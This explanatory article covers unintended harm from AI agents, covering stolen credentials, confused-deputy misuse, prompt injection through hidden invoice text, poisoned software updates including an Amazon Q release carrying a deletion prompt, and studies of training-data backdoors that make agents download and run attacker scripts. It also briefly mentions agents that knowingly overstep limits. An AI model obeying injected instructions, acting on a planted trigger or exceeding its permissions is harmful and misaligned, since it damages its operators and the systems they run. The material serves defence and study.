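# How AI systems cause harm without intending it: stolen credentials, bad updates, misread instructions, excess permissions and automated escalation

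## What does it mean for an AI system to cause harm without malice?

Unintended harm from an AI system is damage the system does without a harmful aim. The problem is most pressing for AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them take actions such as running commands or changing records, often without a person approving each step. Much of what engineers know about it comes from computer security and the older study of industrial accidents, since stolen passwords and runaway machinery existed long before AI.

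In a hypothetical town, the water utility uses an AI agent to monitor tank levels, set pump speeds and manage repair jobs. A thief who copied the agent's access key could switch off the pumps, and the utility's logs would show the agent doing it. An attacker who tampered with the vendor's next update could make the agent ignore low-pressure alarms. If a supervisor typed "clear the backlog before Friday", the agent might close four hundred repair jobs without anyone doing the repairs. If the utility had given the agent control of every pumping station in town when it needed only one, a single wrong pressure setting could affect them all. And if a neighbouring utility ran a similar agent on the same aquifer, each agent might respond to the falling water level by pumping harder, which would lower the level further and prompt the other to pump harder still.

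### Who means harm, the person or the machine?

These cases differ in whether any person intends harm and, separately, in whether the AI system itself pursues a harmful aim, meaning a result that its operators would reject. The two are easy to confuse because "malicious AI" can mean a system used by a criminal or a system with bad goals of its own.

When someone uses a stolen key or a poisoned update, that person intends harm but the AI agent does not. The agent carries out commands that arrive with the right key, or runs the code its vendor supplied. "Semi-malicious" is a fair word for these cases. Misread instructions, spreading errors and automated escalation can cause harm without malice from anyone. Excess permissions differ from the other causes because they don't start the harm. They determine how far the damage goes, whether it began with a theft or a mistake.

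An AI agent can cause the same harm whether or not anyone intends it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), by the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an organisation that gives an agent broad access to company devices so that it can install updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs, which an investigator would want. The agent does both. If an administrator had made the same request just to tidy up, the logs would still be gone, but nobody would have meant any harm. The difference matters when choosing a safeguard, because checking who is asking would stop only the insider. Removing the agent's permission to delete logs would prevent the loss in both cases.

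ASD's ACSC and its partners warn of agents that knowingly overstep a limit to finish an ordinary task. This is a borderline case of harm without malice, because the agent intends no damage but has not misunderstood the limit.

### How researchers have classified the same cases

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts the ways a system can become dangerous into eight categories, based on the cause and whether it happens before or after deployment. The four causes are a deliberate act ("on purpose"), a side effect of poor design ("by mistake"), the system's surroundings ("environment") and the system's changes to itself ("independently"). A hacked AI falls under "on purpose", and a misinterpreted or badly thought-out command falls under "by mistake". An example of "environment" is a cosmic ray that flips one bit of memory.

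One of Yampolskiy's examples of hacking is hard to classify under the two-question scheme. An intruder flips a single sign in the formula that a medical system maximises, and the system starts trying to increase cancer cases instead of reducing them. The system is now working towards harm, but the aim is still the intruder's and the remedy is still to keep intruders out, so the case belongs with the semi-malicious ones.

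Yampolskiy also argued that deliberately malevolent AI is the gravest danger and the hardest to defend against, because its designer can build in every other kind of fault as well. This is hard to dispute as a claim about the worst system anyone could build, but operators can learn little from it about what they will ordinarily face. In an early count, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) found some degree of malicious intent in only 8 of 92 recorded incidents.

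*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), later adapted Yampolskiy's scheme. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from published frameworks in 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues label each risk according to its cause (a human, an AI, or a mixed or unclear source), intent and timing. A risk counts as intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and as unintentional if the outcome is unexpected. Intentional and unintentional risks each make up 35% of the total, with the remainder unclear, and 62% of the risks arise after deployment against 13% before. These are shares of the risks experts have written about, with no record of how likely or severe each one is, so the even split does not mean that attacks and accidents are equally common.

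Neither scheme names all five routes, and some of the placements in this table are therefore inferences.

| Route | Does a person intend harm? | Place in Yampolskiy's grid | MIT labels for entity and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Yes | On purpose, after deployment | Human, intentional |
| Poisoned update | Yes | On purpose, before or after deployment | Human, intentional |
| Misread instruction | No | By mistake, after deployment | AI, unintentional |
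| Excess permissions | Not necessarily | By mistake | Human, unintentional |
| Escalation loop | No | Nearest fit: independently, after deployment | AI or mixed, unintentional |

The escalation loop fits the two schemes worst. Yampolskiy noted that a group of AIs may be dangerous even if each member is safe, but did so when discussing self-improving systems, and Slattery and colleagues found risks from several interacting AIs in only 7% of the frameworks they reviewed. Updates also fit poorly, because both schemes separate risks before deployment from risks after it, while developers, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, retrain and update their systems in continuous cycles.

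*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024), which followed a June 2024 workshop with government and industry, separates the malicious use of AI against infrastructure from vulnerabilities and failures in the AI that operators deploy themselves. All five routes to harm in this report belong to the second group. That grouping is sensible for the person responsible for a utility's pumps, because each route runs through a system that the utility chose to install.

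### Agents, keys and live systems

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. According to ASD's ACSC and its partners, the other components are external tools, data sources, a memory and a planning routine. The agent receives a goal, such as keeping the tanks above half full. The model writes the next step, ordinary software turns it into a command to a tool, the result comes back as more text, and the model writes the step after that. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of the job.

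An agent needs credentials and permissions to turn the text it writes into actions. A credential is a password, key or token that a system uses to identify who is acting. A permission gives a particular person, program or agent the right to read, change or delete something. When the agent at the invented utility sends a command to slow pump 3, the control software checks that the key is the agent's and that the agent's permissions include pump 3, then slows the pump if both are true. The software doesn't check who is really holding the key or whether slowing the pump is a good idea, so it accepts commands from a thief with a copied key and mistaken commands from the real agent. ASD's ACSC and its partners conclude that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk", so they want each agent to have only the permissions its task requires.

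The harm an agent can do also depends on which copy of a system its permissions cover. Real users depend on the production system, while a staging system is a test copy where the same command can do the same thing without hurting anyone. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, recommends that operators first try an AI system on infrastructure built for testing, then on more realistic equipment that is still cut off from the live process, and only then in production. An agent with credentials for both staging and production can undo this separation by sending one command to the wrong system.

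### Where AI sits in a physical plant

Operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical processes, such as power grids, water plants and factories. CISA and its partners also include building management, fire control and door-access systems in their definition. Unlike an error in office computing, an error in these systems can cause physical damage that can't be restored from a backup, such as a burst water main that a utility has to dig up.

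Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to describe such a plant as a stack of levels, with the machinery at level 0 and the business networks at levels 4 and 5. CISA and its partners list established and potential uses of AI at each level.

| Level | What is there | At the invented utility | AI uses listed by CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Pressure gauge, pump motor | Source of data for training predictive models and spotting deviations |
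| 1: local controllers | Devices that regulate one process | The unit that starts and stops a pump | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Monitoring and control systems, operators' screens | Control screen for one pumping station | Predictive models that catch early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management, archives of measurements | Years of flow and pressure readings | Forecasts of maintenance needs, recommendations to operators |
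| 4 and 5: business networks | Ordinary corporate IT | Work orders, purchasing | Language models and agents for business processes, threat detection across plant and office data |

The AI close to the equipment is mostly predictive. A predictive model takes in measurements and returns a number or a category, such as the chance that a bearing will fail within thirty days. A language model can return any text, including any command, and can state a falsehood fluently. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, and they want a person in the loop wherever AI actively controls equipment. They place language models mainly in the business levels, where the models may work on data exported from the plant.

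The invented agent breaks this pattern. It handles work orders at level 4 and pump speeds at levels 1 and 2, so a single stolen key or misread sentence in the office could affect the machinery. In 2024 Crichton and colleagues found no explicit example of generative AI, the family that includes language models, in the reported uses of operational technology. The control-system maker Emerson now markets *Ovation AI Agents* to help staff at power, water and wastewater plants diagnose faults and take "guided action" while operators stay in control. Krans and Idzikowski (2026), in *Agentic AI in OT*, describe industrial software that can start corrective actions itself, and a guest column in Water Online (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that notices a vibrating pump, orders the part and adjusts the flow. These accounts, one of them from a seller, describe what the technology can do but do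 not establish how many plants let AI control their equipment. According to Water Online, the SWAN Americas Alliance, a water-industry group, plans a guidebook for January 2027 on where agents have worked in the sector and where utilities should avoid them.

### Accidents without a culprit

Faults that are trivial on their own can also combine to cause a serious accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed this idea, called normal accident theory, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The theory rests on two properties, complex interactions and tight coupling, which the Norwegian research institute SINTEF explains in *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*. When interactions are complex, parts affect one another in ways that nobody foresaw, often through feedback loops that hide the trouble at first.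 Tightly coupled systems have no natural buffers, so a disturbance in one part reaches the others quickly and strongly. When a system has both properties, operators have too little understanding and too little time. Analysts miss the dangerous combinations because there are so many to check. A plant with 100 components has 100 possible single failures but 161,700 possible sets of three. Perrow also argued that no organisation could meet the demands of both properties, because complex interactions call for staff on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control. He therefore called accidents in such systems "normal", meaning unavoidable in the long run. The theory may apply to AI agents, since ASD's ACSC and its partners describe their components as tightly coupled and interdependent.

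The main objection to Perrow's theory is that it picks out the wrong industries. Perrow put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than sixty years and that airliners rarely crash, while mines and many manufacturing plants, which Perrow rated lower, have poor records. Leveson and her colleagues argue that coupling is a property of a particular design, not of a whole industry. Air traffic control is safe because engineers deliberately loosened its coupling, dividing the airspace into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Perrow himself admitted that he might have inferred the coupling of some systems from how often they had accidents, which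 would make his argument circular.

Leveson and colleagues still accept complexity and coupling as marks of a risky design, and that part of Perrow's theory applies to AI. The theory does not support a verdict on AI in general. Anyone who applies it to a particular deployment has to describe the interactions involved, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets the same condition. At the hypothetical utility, that description would begin with the storage tanks. A full tank is a buffer, so a wrong pump setting may take hours to leave anyone without water. An agent that ran the tanks nearly empty to save electricity would remove that delay, even with every pump, sensor and line of code working as designed.

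## How do stolen credentials turn an AI system against its owner?

An attacker could misuse the hypothetical utility's pump agent by copying its key. The attacker could also break into an outside AI service that the utility had connected to its accounts and use the access stored there, or, without stealing anything, get the agent to misuse its own permissions. In each case, the agent's software may be working as designed, and the utility's logs will show a legitimate account.

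### Copying the agent's key

An agent's credential is often a token, a string of characters that a service issues after a login and a program attaches to each later request. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys and tokens that an organisation never changes, shares among several agents or protects poorly. Some attackers also collect them through infected software packages, a kind of malicious update.

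A thief with the pump agent's key can send commands straight to the control software. These commands never pass through the model, so any rules the developers gave it about what to refuse have no effect. The control software logs the commands under the agent's name. Monitoring tools typically look for departures from an account's normal behaviour, so they have little to flag until the thief does something the agent would not. The thief may go unnoticed for a while if the agent normally sends hundreds of commands a day, including at night and on weekends.

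Some of these keys are already public. In 2025, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, searched public code on the hosting site GitHub. It found 24,008 distinct secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked, according to The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). More of them may work, because there is no standard way to test about 46% of the critical secrets that GitGuardian (2026) finds.

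The access a stolen credential gives depends on the permissions attached to it. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined this on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for building and running agents. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that queried the platform's metadata service, an internal address where a program can look up its own settings. The reply included the credentials of the agent's account. Google creates that account automatically, and its default permissions let the researchers read everything in the customer project's cloud storage. The credentials also let them download private Google software images.

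Unit 42 built the malicious agent in a controlled environment and reported no theft from a customer. A real attacker would have to persuade a customer to deploy a rigged agent or take over an existing one. The agent's token was broad enough in principle to cover Gmail and Google Drive, but the account lacked a second permission needed to read them. Google also confirmed that the account could not alter the software images other customers rely on.

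Google has only partly changed the platform. After Unit 42's disclosure, it revised its documentation and advised customers to replace the default account with one of their own. It has since changed the deployment process, so the original attack code may no longer work. When the security company XM Cyber reported a related weakness in the same platform, Google replied that the services were "working as intended". In July 2026, Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* still listed all four storage permissions that Unit 42 had criticised, now with a note that anyone who can create such an agent can read the project's stored files through it. In June 2026, Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* recommended a separate identity with narrow permissions for each agent, but a customer who makes no choice still gets the shared account that Unit 42 objected to.

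### Breaking into a service that holds its customers' access

Many AI services work inside their customers' accounts with other services, such as email or sales records. They usually get access through OAuth, a standard that lets someone give one service access to an account at another without sharing the password. Suppose the utility's manager sets up an AI assistant to sort her email. The assistant sends her to a page on the email provider's site that lists the access it is requesting. When she clicks "allow", the provider gives the assistant an access token, which works for a limited time, and often a refresh token, which the assistant can exchange for new access tokens without asking her again.

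This is safer than handing over a password, because she can limit the access and cancel it later. But the assistant's maker now stores working tokens for all its customers, and an intruder who copies them can enter those customers' accounts. A second login step, such as a code sent to her phone, won't stop the intruder, because she completed the login before the provider issued the token.

In August 2025 a thief used this kind of access against the customers of Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft. Companies put Drift on their websites and connected it to services such as Salesforce, where they keep customer records. According to Salesloft's account, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, an intruder got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the Salesloft and Drift systems. The intruder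 then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud-computing service, and took the customers' OAuth tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained at the time how the intruder got into GitHub or reached the tokens from there.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's advisory on the theft, reports that the thief used the tokens to export large amounts of data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts from 8 August until at least 18 August. On 9 August the thief also read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August, and on 28 August Google warned customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen. On 3 September Salesloft announced that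 it was taking Drift offline, according to BeyondMachines' *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations* (2025).

The thief also searched the exported records for more credentials, including AWS keys, passwords and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake. The exports included support cases, where customers sometimes paste a password while asking for help. One theft of tokens could therefore lead to break-ins at systems that had never been connected to Drift.

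Salesforce's logs recorded the thief's requests under the account that each customer had set up for Drift, so the account name looked normal. The thief deleted some of the query jobs, but the logs survived. Larsen and colleagues published the network addresses that the requests came from, many of them in the Tor anonymity network, and program names such as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher" so that customers could pick out the thief's requests.

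One employee's choice was enough to expose the hosting company Vercel to a break-in at another company, Context.ai. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the company launched an AI office suite in June 2025, with agents that could act in a user's other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. The security company Trend Micro traces the intrusion to password-stealing malware at Context.ai in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai detected an intruder in its AWS environment, hired investigators, informed one affected customer and closed the environment down. On 19 April, after hearing from Vercel, it announced that the intruder had probably taken OAuth tokens as well.

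According to Vercel's bulletin (2026), the attacker next took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to reach the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into Vercel's internal systems. The attacker then decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings where developers often store database passwords and keys to other services. The attacker obtained values that customers had not marked as "sensitive", an option that prevents anyone from reading them later. Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of affected customers, later found a small number more, and closed the incident on 16 October 2026. It has not published a total. It also warned that the wider compromise of Context.ai's app might affect hundreds of users across many organisations.

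Context.ai detected the intruder about a month before it made its announcement about the tokens. Shutting down the hacked servers could not cancel tokens that had already been copied, which work until they expire or someone revokes them. Vercel's own settings also mattered because, according to Context.ai, they let one employee grant an outside app broad access to company accounts.

### Misusing the agent without stealing its key

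An attacker may not need to steal a credential if the agent will use it on request. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its permissions gets it to use them on their behalf. Ordinary software can have this flaw too, but agents are especially exposed because they accept requests in everyday language and choose which tools to use.

ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrate the problem with a hypothetical organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and deal with suppliers. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool connected to the agent. The tool has no authority over payments, but the attacker uses it to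 send the agent carefully worded requests. The agent uses its own permissions to change contracts and approve payments, which the attacker could not have done directly. The financial system logs these as valid actions by a trusted agent, so the theft takes longer to notice.

Prompt injection can achieve the same result without a break-in. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the documents it is working on as text, and it can't reliably tell which parts it should obey. A fraudster could send the purchasing agent an invoice with an instruction to change the supplier's bank details, written in white on a white background. A clerk wouldn't see the instruction, but the agent might read and follow it. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware, and note that web searches can bring in hostile text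 in the same way.

Logs help even less here than they did with Drift. The real agent sends the command from its usual machine with its own key, so a search for strange network addresses would find nothing. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that its logs name both the agent and the user when an agent acts for someone, and only the agent when it acts on its own authority. After a prompt injection, the user in the log could be an innocent employee who asked for a summary of the day's invoices. To find the cause, an investigator would need a record of what the agent read before it acted. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend keeping such records, but admit that they grow very large and contain a lot of repetition.

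### What a login can do to a power grid

An attack on Ukraine's power distributors on 23 December 2015 shows what stolen credentials can do to physical equipment, although it involved no AI. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, intruders entered three regional distribution companies through remote-access connections, apparently with legitimate credentials. They then manually opened circuit breakers using the companies' own remote administration tools or control software. The attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of each other. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from a programme on the security of operational technology, reports that the attack affected more than 50 substations and left about 225,000 customers without power for several hours.

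The intruders also tried to slow the repairs by erasing computers, corrupting the firmware of communication devices at substations and scheduling the backup power supplies of some servers to switch off. CISA's account is based on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations, and the American investigators could not examine the technical evidence themselves. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) says it is not known how the attackers got the credentials. CyOTE dates the groundwork to May 2014, when deceptive emails probably gave the attackers their first access.

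Poland suffered a similar attack ten years later. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, describes attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms on 29 December 2025. Every farm had a remote-access gateway that was reachable from the internet and accepted a password without a second login step. CERT Polska could not fully reconstruct how the attacker got in, because the attacker had reset the gateways and erased their logs, but it noted that companies in the industry often reuse passwords across sites. Once inside, the attacker used factory-default passwords to disable controllers and other equipment. The farms lost contact with the grid operators but kept generating electricity. The attacker also tried to break into some control-screen computers whose administrator password was different from the default, but failed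 and did no damage to them.

The attacker got further at a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) traces the attacker's route from a wind farm's mobile router, through a private mobile network run by the grid operator, to a plant controller that still had its default administrator password. After exploring the plant's network for a week, the attacker stopped several industrial controllers and locked them with a new password. A steam turbine and a water-treatment system shut down. Staff reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, so customers kept their heat and electricity. The plant at first blamed the shutdown on contractors doing maintenance, which shows how easily an intruder's commands can be mistaken for someone's error.

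Investigators disagree about who was responsible. CERT Polska named a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos named a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026).

These attacks show that an intruder with a working login can stop physical machinery through its ordinary controls. The equipment in both countries was conventional, so the attacks don't show that AI makes a grid easier to attack. But an AI agent with permission to run pumps or breakers would give an intruder another way to reach those controls. It might also save the intruder some preparation, since an agent that manages a whole plant would already have the network layout and control commands that the attacker in Poland spent a week looking for.

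### Shorter lifetimes, separate identities and repeated checks

An organisation can limit the damage from a theft by making its credentials expire quickly. Suppose the utility gives its pump agent a key that lasts 90 days, and a thief is equally likely to copy it at any moment in that period. On average, the thief will have 45 days left to use it. With a token that lasts one hour, the average is 30 minutes.

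The gap narrows if the utility notices the theft, but it remains large. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens 12 days after the first known misuse. If the utility took as long, a thief whose 90-day key had at least 12 days left could use it for 12 days, 576 times the average for the one-hour token. Expiry also works when nobody notices the theft, which matters because 24% of organisations need more than a day to replace or revoke a credential after a possible leak, according to survey figures in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI*.

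A stolen one-hour token has thirty minutes left on average, which is still a long time for software. One of the queries in the Drift theft asked for up to 10,000 records. A thief who ran such a query every ten seconds could copy up to 1.8 million records in thirty minutes. Opening a breaker takes far less time. Short token lifetimes therefore protect better against a theft that takes days than against a single destructive command.

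Short-lived access tokens don't stop a thief who can renew them. Someone who steals a refresh token can collect a new access token every hour until the refresh token expires or is revoked, which is why Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both kinds. Hostile code running inside an agent may be able to request new tokens just as the agent does. Google's newer agent identities address part of this problem by tying each token to a certificate in the agent's environment, so that Google's services reject a copy sent from anywhere else. This should block the kind of attack Unit 42 demonstrated, which took a token out of the agent and used it elsewhere, but it would not stop hostile code that stayed inside the agent. Customers can switch the protection off, although Google strongly discourages this.

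Giving each agent its own identity makes a theft easier to contain. If the utility's pump agent and work-order agent shared one account, a thief who stole the work-order agent's key could run the pumps, and revoking the key would stop both agents. With separate accounts, the utility could deny the work-order agent access to the pumps and revoke its key without interrupting the water supply. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity* says that the company's agent identities are not shared by default and that developers cannot create long-lived keys for them. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend keeping a register of approved agents and refusing access to any agent or key not on it. More than 16% of organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance's figures do not track new AI identities at all, so they would first have to find their agents.

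The utility should also check permissions every time an agent acts. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a hypothetical customer-support agent that checks its permissions only at start-up and then relies on the stored answer. When an attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, the agent keeps using sensitive account functions that should have required a new check, and the attacker moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A check at each request would apply the current rules and take account of any permissions the organisation had withdrawn since start-up.

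If the software checks only the agent's permissions, the purchasing agent's fraudulent payments go through. It can stop a confused deputy by also checking the person behind the request and refusing anyone who has no right to approve payments. Prompt injection can defeat even that check, because the hidden instruction may take effect while the agent is working for an employee who does have that right. The organisation then has to limit what the agent can do at all, or require a person to approve actions such as a change of bank details.

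Many credentials last for years. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that more than 64% of leaked credentials that worked in 2022 still worked when retested in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. Long-lived credentials also make up about 60% of the policy violations the company finds. Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure* reports GitGuardian's count of 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025. GitGuardian profits from concern about leaks, and its retest covers credentials that had already leaked into public code, so the 64% does not show how organisations treat their keys in general. GitGuardian says teams leave old credentials in place because replacing them could bring down a production system, which is a plausible explanation.

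## How can a software update make an AI system harmful?

A software update can make an AI system harmful in three ways. An attacker may slip malicious code into a package that customers trust. Someone may change the model, the data it learns from or the standing instructions it follows. Or the developer may make a mistake.

All of these reach customers through the same channel. At the hypothetical utility, an installer on the server checks the vendor's site every hour, downloads and installs any new version of the pump agent, and restarts the agent. Nobody at the utility reads the new code first. The installer needs administrator rights to replace the agent's files, so anything hidden in the update gets those rights too. Every other customer's installer does the same within the hour, so one bad release can reach hundreds of towns before anyone reports a problem.

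### From one publisher's key to thousands of downloads

LiteLLM is a free program that lets an application send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. So many AI tools depend on it that a developer can install it without choosing to. Most developers get it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of Python code. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI.

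The attack began with Trivy, a security tool that scans software for known weaknesses. Attackers had already tampered with Trivy when LiteLLM's automated build system ran it without specifying which version to use. The scanner ran in the same environment as every other build step, where the long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM were stored. In *Security Townhall Updates*, the company's own account, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) conclude that the tampered scanner read those keys and sent them to the attackers.

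The attacker used the keys to bypass the build system and upload version 1.82.7 straight to PyPI at 10:39 UTC, followed soon after by version 1.82.8. LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean, so customers who inspected it would not have found the malware. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, the malware searched each computer for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and environment variables, then encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's own. The second version was worse because it added a file that Python reads at startup. As the security company Integrity360 explains, the malware then ran with every Python program on the machine, even if nobody used LiteLLM.

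LiteLLM says the poisoned versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and counts more than 119,000 downloads in that time. The longer figure fits the evidence better. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installations a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would produce only about 68,000 downloads, even if every one fetched a poisoned version. But the number of victims is probably well below 119,000, since an automated build may download the same package many times a day.

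Whether a customer got the malware depended largely on whether LiteLLM was pinned. Developers pin a package by naming the exact version to install. If they leave the version open, they get the newest one each time. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official server image did not get the malware, because the company had pinned the components inside it.

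As in the Drift theft, one set of stolen keys could lead to the next, since developers' computers often hold keys for publishing other packages. Datadog Security Labs traces the same campaign through Trivy and several other targets to LiteLLM, and three days later to a telephone-software package called telnyx. According to Trend Micro, the LiteLLM malware was discovered because a bug made it start copies of itself endlessly until the host computer crashed. Without that bug, it might have gone unnoticed for longer.

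### An update that carries instructions for an AI

In July 2025 an attacker tampered with Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that programmers add to their code editor. According to AWS (2025), the attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* (2025), a tagletech blog post that reposts a press report, dates the change to 13 July and the release to 17 July, and puts the extension's installations at nearly one million.

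The harmful part of the update was a prompt telling an AI to delete system and cloud resources. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database of software flaws, describes the surrounding code as designed to call Amazon's Q command-line tool, an agent that can run commands on the programmer's computer. The update didn't need deletion code because it would have started an agent that the programmer already trusted and that would have used the programmer's permissions. A scanner that looks for known malware has little to detect in such an update because the dangerous instructions are written in ordinary English.

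A syntax error stopped the code from working, so nobody learned whether the agent would have carried out the attacker's instructions. AWS found no changes to customers' systems. According to BeyondMachines, the attacker contacted the news site 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater".

### What a digital signature proves

Many publishers sign their updates. The publisher's software computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of the file and uses a secret key to turn it into a signature. The customer's installer computes the hash again and checks it against the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if even one character has changed since the signing. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the key signed this exact file, but the file may still be unsafe, and the signer may not have been the publisher.

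A signature on Amazon's tampered extension would have been genuine, because Amazon released the file. LiteLLM began signing its server images after the attack, which helps if a thief steals only the key for uploading releases. If the signing key is in the same build environment, the thief can take both keys. Dholakia and Jaff therefore plan to separate security scans from publishing and to replace the long-lived publishing keys with short-lived ones. Making these keys short-lived has the same benefits and limits as doing so for an agent's own tokens.

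PyPI also offers attestations, which are signed records of how a project built a release. Customers can use them to notice when a release did not come from the project's usual process. Requiring attestations could have exposed the LiteLLM upload, which bypassed that process, but would not have caught the Amazon release because it went through the usual process.

### Poisoned training data

A vendor can deliver a harmful model even if none of the vendor's software contains malicious code. In pretraining, a language model learns from a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, developers train it on smaller, selected data so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Anyone who publishes on the web can try to get text into the pretraining data. If they succeed, the model may have a backdoor, which means it behaves normally until its input contains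 a particular trigger. Testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to find the backdoor, and customers receive the model as a routine upgrade.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested an assumption from earlier studies that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger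 appeared.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 means noticeably broken text, and the trigger raised it by more than 200.

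The small number makes the result look broader than it is. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, where the trigger switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the tested models were far smaller than leading models.

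*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) showed that a backdoor can survive post-training and make an agent act. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a folder path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. When the path appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a script from the attacker's server. The attacker could change that script at any time after the model's release.

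With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the mid-sized one and 13.1% for the smallest. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. The most effective poison looked like routine technical writing, such as a note about a server repair that mentioned the command as a normal step. Documents that imitated conversations with an AI worked on only 3.2% of prompts.

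The strong result required about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than the gibberish attack. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a rare string of characters. The agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20% with the full number of documents. Each percentage comes from a single training run.

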